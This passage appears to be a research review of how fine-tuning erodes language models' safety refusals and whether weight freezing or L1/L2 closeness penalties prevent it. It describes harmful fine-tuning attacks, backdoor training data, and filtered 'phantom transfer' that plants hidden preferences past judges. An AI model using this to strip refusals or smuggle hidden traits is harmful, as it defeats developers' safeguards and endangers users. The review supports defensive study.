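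Suppose the ten regions together contain 100 neurons, with 62 in every region. The IoU can fall to 0.16 only if at least 55 of those 62 also matter for ordinary tasks. For the other three models, the same calculation gives at least four fifths of the shared neurons. So most of the neurons shared across the datasets were ones the model also uses for ordinary instructions.

This makes sense, because refusing a request requires understanding it first. It is also a problem for any method that relies on the new task not changing the safety weights. Li, Su and colleagues identified the ordinary-task neurons with a filtered version of Alpaca, and this kind of instruction data weakened refusals in experiments by Cao and colleagues. A neuron can matter for Alpaca without being changed by fine-tuning on it, since its weights may already be suitable. But when the new task does require changes, they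 may well affect neurons that refusals need.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about directions in the weight matrices. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it and found the strongest directions in the difference. Other work on defences had treated such directions as a safety subspace. If these directions were specific to safety, they should affect harmfulness more than performance on ordinary tasks.

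In one experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then kept only the part of the weight change that lay along some of these directions. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-3B, with harmfulness scored from 1 to 5 by a judge model:

| Part of the change kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.47 |
| Strongest quarter of the directions | 64% | 1.58 |
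| Strongest half | 65% | 1.69 |
| Strongest three quarters | 68% | 1.76 |
| All | 73% | 1.99 |

Accuracy and harmfulness rose together, so using these directions to select part of the change did not separate mathematical ability from harm. In separate runs on purely useful and purely harmful data, the strongest directions increased both usefulness and harmfulness more than random directions did. The model's behaviour seems to change easily along these directions, whatever the training data.

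Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the weight changes from useful, harmful and safety training. If safety had its own subspace, safety training and harmful training should change it in opposite ways. But the change from harmful training overlapped more with the change from useful training than with the reverse of the change from the original alignment. In models that had received safety-only training, the largest overlap was between the useful and safety changes.

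Wei and colleagues looked for directions in the finished model that matter for refusals and are perpendicular to those that matter for ordinary tasks, while Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the directions in which training had moved the weights. Their results don't directly contradict each other, because a finished model could have some directions used only for refusals even if most changes from training affect everything at once. Ponkshe and colleagues' result matters more for L1-SP, because the penalty acts on weight changes. But it doesn't rule out a sparse set of safety weights, since a few individual weights need not line up with any of the strongest directions.

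*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* likewise found that the neurons for safety and for helpfulness overlap heavily, though it also argues that safety neurons are sparse. The two claims are compatible because a small group of neurons can be essential to safety and also serve other functions.

### Does freezing the region keep the refusals?

The removal experiments show that certain weights are necessary for refusals, since damaging a few of them can break refusals in an otherwise unchanged model. They don't show that freezing those weights is enough to preserve refusals while other weights change, because refusals may depend on the other weights too.

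Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a few Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase.

| Share of weights frozen | Harmful-answer rate, 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

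Freezing weights helped with ten examples. With fifty or a hundred, it made almost no difference unless two thirds of the weights were frozen, and even then it helped very little. The absolute rates are surprisingly high, given that Qi and colleagues measured only 16.1% for the same model after a full pass over Alpaca. The keyword scoring may exaggerate the damage, and the training settings may also have differed.

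Li, Yao and colleagues reported a much better result. When they froze their band of middle layers during fine-tuning, the models kept most of their refusals. They fine-tuned on either ordinary instructions or backdoor data, which teach a model to respond in a particular way to a trigger. Their backdoor data contained no harmful content. The 2025 conference version, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, refers more broadly to fine-tuning attacks.

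Li, Su and colleagues also list Zhao and colleagues among those who found that freezing preserves safety, but Zhao and colleagues' experiment did not test freezing. They gave models extra safety training before fine-tuning them on school mathematics. This extra training changed only safety neurons that did not overlap with the neurons used for general text, in the hope that the mathematics training would not alter them. After the mathematics training, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 26% of requests instead of 41%, and Mistral-7B to 41% instead of 79%, with almost the same mathematics accuracy. These results support the idea that refusals are more fragile when safety neurons are also used for ordinary tasks.

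The real dispute is therefore between Wei et al. and Li, Yao et al. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee et al. (2026) resolve part of it by freezing layers and training on harmful data. They first froze the exact layers that Li, Yao et al. had published for four models, then chose their own layers for six others.

| Experiment | What was frozen | Fine-tuning data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
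| Wei and colleagues | 10–67% of weights, scattered | 10–100 Alpaca examples | some protection at 10 examples, little at 50 or more |
| Li, Yao and colleagues | 16–33% of layers | ordinary or backdoor data | most refusals kept |
| Lee and colleagues, published layers | the same layers | 100 harmful examples | 0–19% of harmful requests refused |
| Lee and colleagues, own layers | 50–83% of layers | 100 harmful examples | at most 4% refused |

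Before fine-tuning, the models in the last two rows refused more than 90% of the requests. Lee and colleagues could not distinguish the results of freezing the published layers from those of freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Freezing the published layers therefore doesn't protect against a customer who deliberately trains on many harmful examples, though it may still help when the data is ordinary.

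Freezing layers preserved refusals better when there was little harmful data. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing harmful requests after training on ten harmful examples but had largely stopped by twenty-five. When 5% of a hundred training examples were harmful, the model still learned its task and refused between 74% and 92% of harmful requests. When 15% were harmful, it refused at most 14% of those requests. Freezing might therefore help a company whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples.

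Refusal rates also understate the benefit of freezing the lower layers. When these layers were frozen during training on a hundred harmful examples, 30% of the model's answers contained no standard refusal but were still rated safe by a judge model, compared with 7% without freezing. About two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning.

One possible reason the results on harmless data still disagree is that Wei and colleagues froze scattered weights, while Li, Yao and colleagues froze whole layers. Wei and colleagues ranked the weights separately within each row of a matrix, so even in their most restrictive run, about 30% of the weights coming into each neuron could change. A frozen layer, by contrast, always computes the same function of its inputs. If this difference is the reason, it favours the group lasso, which can freeze whole neurons, over L1-SP, which also leaves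 scattered weights unchanged. But the two experiments also used different training data and settings, so only a direct comparison could confirm the explanation.

### How refusals fail when the region is frozen

One explanation, suggested by Wei and colleagues, is that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Li, Su and colleagues raise the related possibility that neurons outside a frozen region come to function like those inside it.

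Lee and colleagues tested this more directly. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state with the original's. If refusals returned, the layers above that one could still produce them from an undamaged state. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the state at layer 15 restored at least half of the refusals that this method could recover. When they froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning, they had to replace the state at layer 27 or 28 to get the same effect, which shows that the damage had moved to layers that could still change.

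As Lee and colleagues froze more layers of Llama, the L2 norm of the total weight change fell to 55% of its value without freezing, while the average change in each trainable matrix rose to 157%. The refusals still disappeared, so in this case a model closer to the reference in weight space, with more of its weights unchanged, was no better at refusing.

A second explanation is that the frozen layers detect harmful requests but don't control whether the model refuses them. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original models' internal states, then applied it to the fine-tuned models. Given one request of each kind, it still scored the harmful one higher between 75% and 99.5% of the time. The models' internal states separated the requests almost as well before safety training. Recognising harm therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining,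 while safety training connects that recognition to refusal. Li, Yao and colleagues chose layers that distinguish malicious requests from normal ones, so freezing those layers may preserve the recognition but still let fine-tuning change its connection to refusal.

The linear model with two features lost its refusals in this way, without forming a new pathway. Freezing its coefficient for harmful requests would have made no difference, because fine-tuning never changed that coefficient.

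The search may also have missed some of the important weights, as the low overlaps between datasets suggest. But this can't be the whole explanation, since refusals failed even when Lee and colleagues froze most of the network. All six of their models refused less than a third of harmful requests when only the lowest four layers could change, and five of the six refused at most 16% when only the top four could.

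OLMo-2-13B was the exception and still refused 57% to 69% of the time when only its top four layers could change. When only the last layer could change, a judge model rated none of its answers unsafe. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network protected both OLMo models less, so the position of the trainable weights mattered as well as their number. Llama showed no such protection even with a single trainable layer, which suggests that a rule for choosing which weights are safe to change in one model may not work in another.

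## Whether few changed weights means little changed behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmful data removed Llama-3.1-8B's refusals even when only one layer could change. A calculation relates such losses to how far each weight moves and how sensitive refusals are to that weight.

### Estimating the effect on refusals

The calculation needs a refusal score that varies smoothly with the weights. A refusal rate is unsuitable because a small weight change usually flips no answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a better score, based on the numbers a model gives to every possible token before it writes the first token of an answer. Higher numbers mean higher probabilities. The score is the highest number among tokens that typically open a refusal minus the highest among tokens that typically open a compliant answer. The model leans towards refusing when the score is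 positive and towards complying when it is negative.

Let s_j be the slope of the average margin with respect to weight j, which measures how sensitive refusals are to that weight. For small changes,

change in margin ≈ s·δ = Σ s_j·δ_j

The four-weight toy model had δ = (0, 0, 0.4, −0.3). If its sensitivities are (2, 0, −1, 1), the margin changes by −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7. Refusals depend most on the first weight, but that weight did not change, so it contributes nothing.

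Two limits on this change follow from the two norms. These limits and the worked examples below are arithmetic, not published findings about language models.

|s·δ| ≤ max|s_j| · ‖δ‖₁

|s·δ| ≤ ‖s‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂

The L1 bound comes from replacing every sensitivity with the largest one. The L2 bound holds because s·δ is the length of s times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, which is at most 1. The margin shifts by the full L1 bound if only the most sensitive weight moves, and by the full L2 bound if every weight moves in proportion to its sensitivity.

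The number of changed weights affects the two bounds only through the norms. If fine-tuning changes 1% of the weights, each by the same amount as when it changes all of them, the L1 norm is 100 times smaller but the L2 norm is only 10 times smaller.

Suppose that safety depends either on a million weights with a sensitivity of 0.001 each or on 100 weights with a sensitivity of 0.1 each. In both cases, the vector of sensitivities s has norm ‖s‖₂ = 1.

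| Where safety rests | Largest shift with ‖δ‖₁ = 5 | Largest shift with ‖δ‖₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a million weights, 0.001 each | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 100 weights, 0.1 each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With 100 sensitive weights, moving each by 0.05 uses up both budgets exactly. With a million sensitive weights, the worst change allowed by the L2 budget moves each by 0.0005. That change has an L1 norm of 500, which is 100 times the L1 budget.

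At a fixed L1 budget, L1-SP is more likely to fail if safety depends on a few sensitive weights than if it depends on many. A sparse change can reach only a few weights, and when safety depends on many, none of them matters much.

### The new task needs its own change

Holding the budget fixed ignores the purpose of fine-tuning. A developer wants a certain improvement on the new task and accepts whatever weight change it takes, so a fairer comparison would measure how much safety the model loses per unit of improvement.

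Let t_j be the improvement on the task when weight j moves by one unit, and let s_j now be the safety lost by the same move. To first order, a change δ to the weights improves the task by t·δ and reduces safety by s·δ. Among changes that improve the task by one unit, the one with the smallest L1 norm moves only the weight with the largest |t_j|, so it reduces safety by s_j/t_j for that weight. The one with the smallest L2 norm moves every weight in proportion to t_j and reduces safety by s·t/‖t‖₂².

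If t = (3, 1, 1, 1), the L1 solution moves the first weight by 1/3. The L2 solution moves it by 0.25 and the others by about 0.083 each.

| Safety lost per unit of movement, s | Safety lost, smallest L1 change | Safety lost, smallest L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.75 |
| (0, 3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

In both of the first two rows, safety depends on a single weight, but L1 does worse in one and better in the other. The result depends on whether the weights that matter for refusals are also the ones that help the task most, so sparsity alone does not determine it.

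The L2 figure is an average of s_j/t_j over all the weights, with each counted in proportion to t_j². The L1 figure is the same ratio for a single weight. A real L1-SP run changes more than one weight, because a weight's gradient usually shrinks as the weight changes. Its result is therefore also an average, but mainly over the weights with the largest new-task gradients. L1-SP should lose less safety than L2-SP if those weights have a lower ratio than the rest, but no one seems to have measured whether they do.

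One advantage of spreading the change is that unrelated side effects can cancel. Suppose a million weights help the task equally, with t_j = 1, and each changes the margin by 0.001 per unit of movement, up or down at random. If one weight provides one unit of improvement, the margin shifts by 0.001. If all million contribute equally to that improvement, the side effects mostly cancel and the margin shifts by only about 0.000001. But if every side effect lowers the margin, the loss is 0.001 either way. Instruction data may be closer to this second case, because every example trains the model to answer.

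Ponkshe and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems and harmful examples gives some evidence on how much the two sets of weights overlap. They also tried removing the part of the change that lay along the strongest alignment directions. Mathematics accuracy fell faster than when they removed the same number of random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. For a similar reduction in harm, removing the alignment directions therefore reduced mathematics accuracy more than removing random ones.

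Guo and colleagues tested whether choosing data with little overlap would protect refusals. They picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. Full fine-tuning on these examples still raised the harmful-answer rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6% to 53%, compared with 76% for 100 random examples. A different selection method gave 67%, and on a version of the model with extra safety training, that method did worse than random selection (71% against 63%). Low overlap at the start seems to reduce the damage in most cases but not to prevent it. However, even the lowest overlap in the dataset may not be close to zero.

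### Random changes and the safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four chat models, scaled to the size of each layer, and used keyword matching to count how many of 80 harmful requests the models refused. Within a certain distance of the original weights, the models refused as reliably as before. Beyond that distance, refusals disappeared almost at once. Peng and colleagues named the region where refusals survive the safety basin. Scores on mathematics, history and policy questions instead declined gradually from the starting point.

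The margin helps explain the sharp edge. A request with a margin of 2 still gets a refusal after the margin has dropped by 1.9, but probably not after it has dropped by 2.1. If many requests have similar margins, the model stops refusing them at about the same distance. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that basins appear when each answer is scored as right or wrong, while scores based on probabilities change smoothly. They argue that the basins are not just an effect of the cut-off, because inside a basin a model often words its answer differently and still gets it right. Even so, the margin can change while the refusal rate stays the same.

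The basin can be wide because a random change is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including s. With n weights, a random change typically shifts the margin by about 1/√n as much as the worst change of the same L2 length. For 7 billion weights, that is about 1/84,000. Similarly, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that if refusals are sensitive to d directions out of n, a random change has on average only d/n of its squared length in those directions.

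Fine-tuning does not change weights at random. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of 520 harmful requests that it answered rose from 0.2% to 95.4%. When they mixed in 100 examples of safe answers, the share stayed at 0.2%. They say the first model left the basin and the second stayed inside it. This describes the results fairly but explains little, because the edge of the basin along the fine-tuning path is just the point where the model stops refusing.

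The basin does allow a guarantee in terms of L2 distance. Chen, Wei and colleagues show that if a model adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to its weights before answering, its average score on any test scored from 0 to 1 can change by at most ‖δ‖₂/(σ√(2π)). The factor 1/(σ√(2π)) is the kind of constant that the earlier bound L × ε left unspecified. Qwen2.5-7B tolerates noise of σ = 0.003, which makes the constant about 133.

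A tighter version of the theorem allows slightly larger changes. If the noisy model refuses 90% of requests before fine-tuning, the theorem guarantees that it will still refuse at least half of them only up to an L2 distance of about 0.004. Changing a single weight by that amount would reach the limit. The limit is so small because the guarantee covers changes in every direction, including the worst one, and it is no larger when only a few weights change.

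### Equal distances in different directions

Chen, Wei and colleagues also compared the effects of changing Qwen2.5-7B's weights by the same L2 distance in different directions. The model's scores for safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed the same in random directions up to the edge of the basin, but all four collapsed at the smallest distance tested in the worst direction the researchers could find by optimisation.

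Fine-tuning lay between these extremes. They drew a line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones and tested models along it, including points beyond the fine-tuned model:

- In the direction of Qwen's own long-context version of the model, safety held up about as well as in a random direction.
- In the direction of a model trained on Alpaca, the safe region was narrower.
- In the direction of a model trained for ten steps on harmful examples, refusals collapsed quickly while the other abilities stayed intact.

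Direction therefore affects which abilities a change damages as well as how far a model can move before the damage starts.

Fine-tuning affects safety much more than random weight changes do, even with ordinary data. Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B on instruction data for 200 steps of AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00002, and harmful compliance rose from 3% to between 41% and 71%. A weight that moved the same way at every step would have ended about 0.004 from where it started. Chen, Wei and colleagues estimate, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged when the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. The models and tests differ, but it seems clear that the smaller change, from fine-tuning, did far more harm.

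Cao and colleagues found something similar when they applied classifiers from the original models to the internal states of the fine-tuned ones, as Lee and colleagues did. In the models whose refusals had weakened, the state at the end of the request had typically moved by about half the distance between harmful and harmless requests. The classifiers still separated the two kinds as well as before, because the movement did not bring them closer together along the direction the classifiers used. But just before the answer began, the states for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the typical separation was 38% of its original size.

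Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report another asymmetry in *AsFT*, which bases a training method on the direction of weight changes. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version to get an alignment direction. The aligned model kept its refusals over a long distance along this direction but lost them after a short move in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. Moving far enough backwards along the alignment direction would reach the unaligned model, so even this direction can be safe only up to a point.

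Their explanation is less convincing than their measurement, because being perpendicular to the alignment direction cannot by itself make a change harmful. They found that harmful updates to Llama-2-7B were almost perpendicular to that direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, and concluded that perpendicular changes are the dangerous ones. But random directions are also nearly perpendicular to it (they report a cosine of 0.0085), and Peng and colleagues found that moving the weights a considerable distance in random directions was safe. The comparison of the two cosines is also hard to interpret, since unrelated directions among 7 billion weights would normally have a cosine of about 0.00001.

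### Where the first-order estimate fails

The estimate s·δ ignores how the effects of different weights combine. Suppose two successive layers each multiply a signal by 1, and fine-tuning raises both factors to 1.5. The first-order estimate is that the output doubles, but the output rises to 2.25 times its old value.

The estimate also depends on the choice of score. Springer and colleagues assume that the reference model already gives ideal answers on safety examples, so its expected loss there is at a minimum. Because the slope is zero at a minimum, a first-order estimate would count every small change as harmless. But for a small weight change δ, the loss grows as ½·δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a change in each direction.

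If nearly all of the sensitivity lies along a single direction s, the loss becomes ½(s·δ)², and the difference between concentrated and spread-out safety grows. An L1 budget of 5 allows a loss of up to 0.125 when safety depends on 100 weights, but only 0.0000125 when it depends on a million.

Guo and colleagues measured how sensitivity is distributed among the 64 strongest directions in each weight matrix. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions. A direction in weight space can mix every weight in a matrix, so refusals can depend on few directions and still depend on millions of weights. The result therefore does not settle which of the two cases is closer to the truth.

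**Curvature of the task loss.** Fine-tuning can start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and still turn towards them, because changing one weight alters the gradients of others. Suppose the changes in two weights are a and b, and the task loss is

½(a − 1)² + ½ab + ½b²

At the start, the gradient for b is zero. As a grows, the gradient for b becomes a/2 and pushes b down. Training ends at a = 1.33 and b = −0.67. If refusals depend only on b, the estimate from the first gradient misses all of the damage.

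Springer and colleagues prove a general version for training without a penalty. When the first gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions but curvature bends the path towards them, the distance moved in those directions grows with the square of training time, and the safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply the safety loss by sixteen.

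An L1 penalty can prevent this turn, at least in the two-weight example. With λ = 0.4, a settles at 0.6 and the gradient for b reaches only 0.3, which is below the threshold of λ, so b stays at exactly zero. The model still makes 63% of the possible improvement on the task. With λ = 0.2, the gradient exceeds the threshold and b ends at −0.27. L2-SP reduces the movement of b but cannot prevent it at any strength. L1-SP has this advantage only if the sensitive directions line up with individual weights.

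Springer and colleagues found experimental support for parts of their theory. They confirmed that the sensitivity of safe answers is concentrated in a few directions, but they could not measure the curvature effect because it requires too much computation. They also calculated an overlap score, an estimate of δᵀFδ, for models fine-tuned on seven datasets. The score mostly separated the datasets that made models more harmful from the others under full fine-tuning, but not under LoRA.

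They describe the loss of safety as unavoidable, but some of their results do not fit that. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 before fine-tuning, and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics problems.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama on 100 Alpaca examples, then remeasured how sensitive its refusals were to weight changes. In one matrix of the last layer, the largest value in the Fisher matrix rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. The Fisher matrix contains squared slopes, so the slope rose by a factor of about 3.3. A developer who calculates s only once, at the reference model, may therefore underestimate the effect of later weight changes.

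The lost refusals may explain part of this rise. If a model chooses only between refusing and complying, a margin of 5 corresponds to a refusal probability of 99.3%, which hardly changes when the margin shifts slightly. When the margin falls to 0, the slope of the log-probability is about 75 times steeper, even if each weight affects the margin just as it did before. But this would raise the sensitivity of every layer, and Guo and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the middle layers, so the lost refusals cannot be the whole explanation.

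Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, report much more stability. They calculated the loss on each of 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The two sets of losses had correlations between 0.85 and 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 for other kinds of text. They conclude that safety behaviour survives in a separate region that fine-tuning barely disturbs.

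A correlation between losses is weak evidence that behaviour changed little, because it ignores any shift that affects all requests equally. If losses of 8, 9 and 10 fall to 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is still perfect. The test set also contains only requests, without answers, so the loss seems to measure how well the model predicts the wording of a harmful request, not whether it refuses.

### Drift during harmless fine-tuning

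In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while they fine-tuned it on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. They had first trained separate copies on two collections of harmful answers to get two danger directions, and another copy on safety preferences to get a safety direction. At each step of fine-tuning, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction.

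The model moved steadily along both danger directions and hardly at all along the safety direction. Its safety score fell only from 5 to 4 over the first 6 units of movement. The score then dropped below 1, even though the model was moving more slowly. If the effect were proportional to distance, as the first-order estimate assumes, most of the drop would have come in those first 6 units. The delay fits a margin that shrinks for some time before many answers flip.

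The label "danger direction" may be too specific. Wang and colleagues found the danger directions by training on example answers, the same method they used for Dolly, but found the safety direction by training on preferences. Some movement along the danger directions could therefore reflect what any training on example answers does to a model. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful training change the weights in overlapping ways, which makes this more likely.

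Cao and colleagues saw a similar delay. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the model's internal separation between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer fell to about 50% of its original size in the first 25 of 200 steps, and it ended at 45%. By step 25, roughly nine tenths of the internal change had happened, but only about two fifths of the eventual rise in harmful compliance. A developer who checks only the refusal rate early in a run could miss most of the damage.

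## Tests of closeness penalties on language models

Literature searches found no study that fine-tunes a language model with an L1 penalty towards its safety-tuned weights and then measures its refusals. In the two closest experiments, Kim and colleagues measured refusals but used a squared penalty, and Feng and colleagues used the L1 penalty but measured whether models picked up hidden preferences. Other researchers have penalised changes in a model's outputs or internal states instead of its weights.

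### Squared penalties and refusals

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two sets of harmless instructions, with and without an L2 penalty on changes to the weights. They also tried averaging the weights during training. They sent each model 520 harmful requests and counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. A judge model scored general usefulness from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks.

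| Data and method | Harmful-answer rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly, no penalty | 16.0% | 4.46 |
| Dolly, L2 penalty | 14.4% | 3.81 |
| Dolly, weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 |
| Alpaca, no penalty | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca, L2 penalty | 18.5% | 4.13 |
| Alpaca, weight averaging | 3.1% | 5.38 |

On Dolly the penalty preserved eight refusals out of 520, and on Alpaca none, yet the model became clearly less useful. This is discouraging for closeness penalties in general. But Kim and colleagues report results for only one penalty strength, which they do not state, so a better setting might change the outcome.

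Weight averaging did much better. After each training step, the method updates a running average of the weights:

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

The average is meant to retain some of the safety-tuned model. Averaging also worked on two other models fine-tuned on Dolly, reducing the rate from 63.5% to 3.1% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 1.5% for Phi-3. Well-chosen training settings alone reduced the rates to 13.3% and 18.3%. Averaging protected less against requests that disguise their purpose. On one set of such requests, Llama's rate fell only from 57.5% to 37.3%, and Qwen's from 83.1% to 70.6%.

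It is unclear why averaging works, because the published formula doesn't seem able to produce these results. Kim and colleagues give η as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. Even at 0.25, the starting weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps, so the average should behave almost exactly like the ordinary fine-tuned model. Perhaps the program mixed each new set of weights with the reference model's weights instead. That would shrink every entry of δ by a quarter at each step, which is L2-SP with a very strong pull. It would explain why a larger η preserved more refusals, and why mixing only every fifth step let the rate climb back to 12.1%. It doesn't explain as well why usefulness fell to 3.29 at η = 0.4, where the model should have been closest to its starting point.

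MT-Bench also measures general usefulness, not how much a model has learned from Dolly or Alpaca, so a method that mostly undid the fine-tuning could score well in both columns of the table.

Two other groups tested elastic weight consolidation, a version of L2-SP that pulls harder on the weights to which the old task is more sensitive. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, first gave LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data:

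| New task | Harmful-answer rate, without → with penalty | Task score, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0% → 44.8% | 24.8% → 23.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6.2% → 1.6% | 95.4% → 92.2% |
| Python code | 46.4% → 8.7% | 20.7% → 8.5% |

On the coding task, the penalty preserved many refusals, but the model scored less than half as high as it did without the penalty. On mathematics, the penalty lowered the score only slightly, but the model still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

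Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three models on four harmless datasets in turn and averaged the results over the four stages. The same kind of penalty cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-answer rate from 36.7% to 17.4%, with no loss in task scores. It barely helped Llama-3.1-8B (44.2% to 40.2%) or Qwen3-4B (16.6% to 14.1%). On a second set of harmful requests, Llama's rate was slightly higher with the penalty (31.0%) than without it (27.8%), though both figures varied by several points between runs.

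### When penalties helped a model pick up a hidden preference

Feng and colleagues mainly used two kinds of experiment to test whether penalties and other limits on training stop a model from learning a bias that barely shows in its training data.

In subliminal learning, a teacher model gets an instruction, for example to love cats, and then writes sequences of numbers. A student model with the same starting weights trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal, although cats never appear in its training data.

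Phantom transfer uses ordinary text instead of numbers. A teacher model with a preference, for example for Catholicism, answers everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Filters then remove any answer that mentions Catholicism or that a judge model flags as suspicious, and the student model trains on the rest.

The number experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10,000 sequences, and the phantom-transfer experiments used Gemma-3-4B. These are the shares of answers that named the target:

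| Experiment | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, rank-128 LoRA | 0% | 80% | 78% |
| Phantom transfer, rank-256 LoRA | 26% | 38% | 52% |
| Phantom transfer, full fine-tuning | 14% | 19% | 21% |

So the penalties strengthened the unwanted side effect instead of preventing it. In the first row, the student did not pick up the preference at all without a penalty.

Each figure in the table comes from a single run. In the numbers experiments, Feng and colleagues tried three strengths of each penalty at two learning rates, then used two more random seeds to repeat the combination that transferred the preference most strongly. They ran the high-rank students without a penalty with only one seed. In the phantom transfer experiments, they ran every strength with two seeds. Choosing the strength with the most transfer is a fair way to test whether a penalty can amplify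 a hidden preference, but it doesn't show what would happen at a strength a developer chose for other reasons.

The penalty acts on δ itself only in the last row of the table. In the LoRA rows, the penalties act on the two thin factor matrices, which tends to lower the rank of the change. For the rank-128 students, the L2 penalty cut the average effective rank from 37 to 1.4, and the L1 penalty cut it to 21. Low rank encourages transfer even without a penalty. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 LoRA student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. The big jump in the first row may therefore come from low rank, which L1-SP on the full weights doesn't produce.

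The increase in the last row may be partly chance. Each rate is based on 400 answers, so a five-point difference is about two standard errors, even before accounting for variation between training runs and the choice of the best penalty strength. Feng and colleagues describe the penalties as barely affecting full fine-tuning. Still, these runs show no sign that L1-SP protected the model.

The paper does not report how many entries of δ were exactly zero. There were probably few, in which case the closest test of L1-SP on a language model did not really test sparse changes. The L1-SP run used λ = 0.03, so a weight stays at its reference value only if Adam's proposed step is less than 3% of the learning rate. Even when a weight's gradients are pure noise, Adam's usual settings produce a step that small only about one time in ten.

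### Why a simple change might win

Feng and colleagues suggest that penalties favour simple solutions and that a hidden preference is a simple one. A student can fit the teacher's numbers by memorising thousands of separate details, or by learning a single preference for cats that makes all the sequences slightly more likely. A penalty discourages memorising the many details more than it discourages the single change, so the student becomes more likely to learn the preference.

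Some of their other results support this. With 500,000 different sequences, students of every rank and the fully fine-tuned student acquired the preference, presumably because memorising that many sequences is harder than learning what they have in common. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences forty times did not have this effect at high ranks. The preference also took a simple form in some of the weight changes. The rank-128 student trained with the L1 penalty still gave 71% cat answers when only the strongest direction in each matrix of its weight change was kept, compared with 80% for the whole change.

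The evidence is weaker for full fine-tuning. After phantom transfer with L1-SP, the model named the target in 19% of answers with the whole change, but in only 2% with just the eight strongest directions in each matrix. More complicated traits also behaved differently. For example, a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and never transferred under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues treat simplicity as a hypothesis.

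A penalty that amplifies a newly acquired preference could still reduce the loss of refusals. The reference model has no special preference for cats, and the training data favours one, however faintly. By contrast, the reference model already refuses harmful requests, and harmless training data usually contains none, so it doesn't directly reward answering them.

But if the explanation is right, a penalty might weaken refusals, though no one has tested this. "Answer whatever the user asks" may be a simpler way to fit general instruction data than thousands of small adjustments to individual topics, and the penalty might then favour it.

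### Keeping a bad lesson narrow

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes the original case. Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security holes, and the models then suggested self-harm and expressed racist views in answer to questions unrelated to code.

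Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a provider could prevent this during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on about 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one of four subjects. One defence was a KL penalty, which adds to the loss

0.1 × KL(fine-tuned model, reference model)

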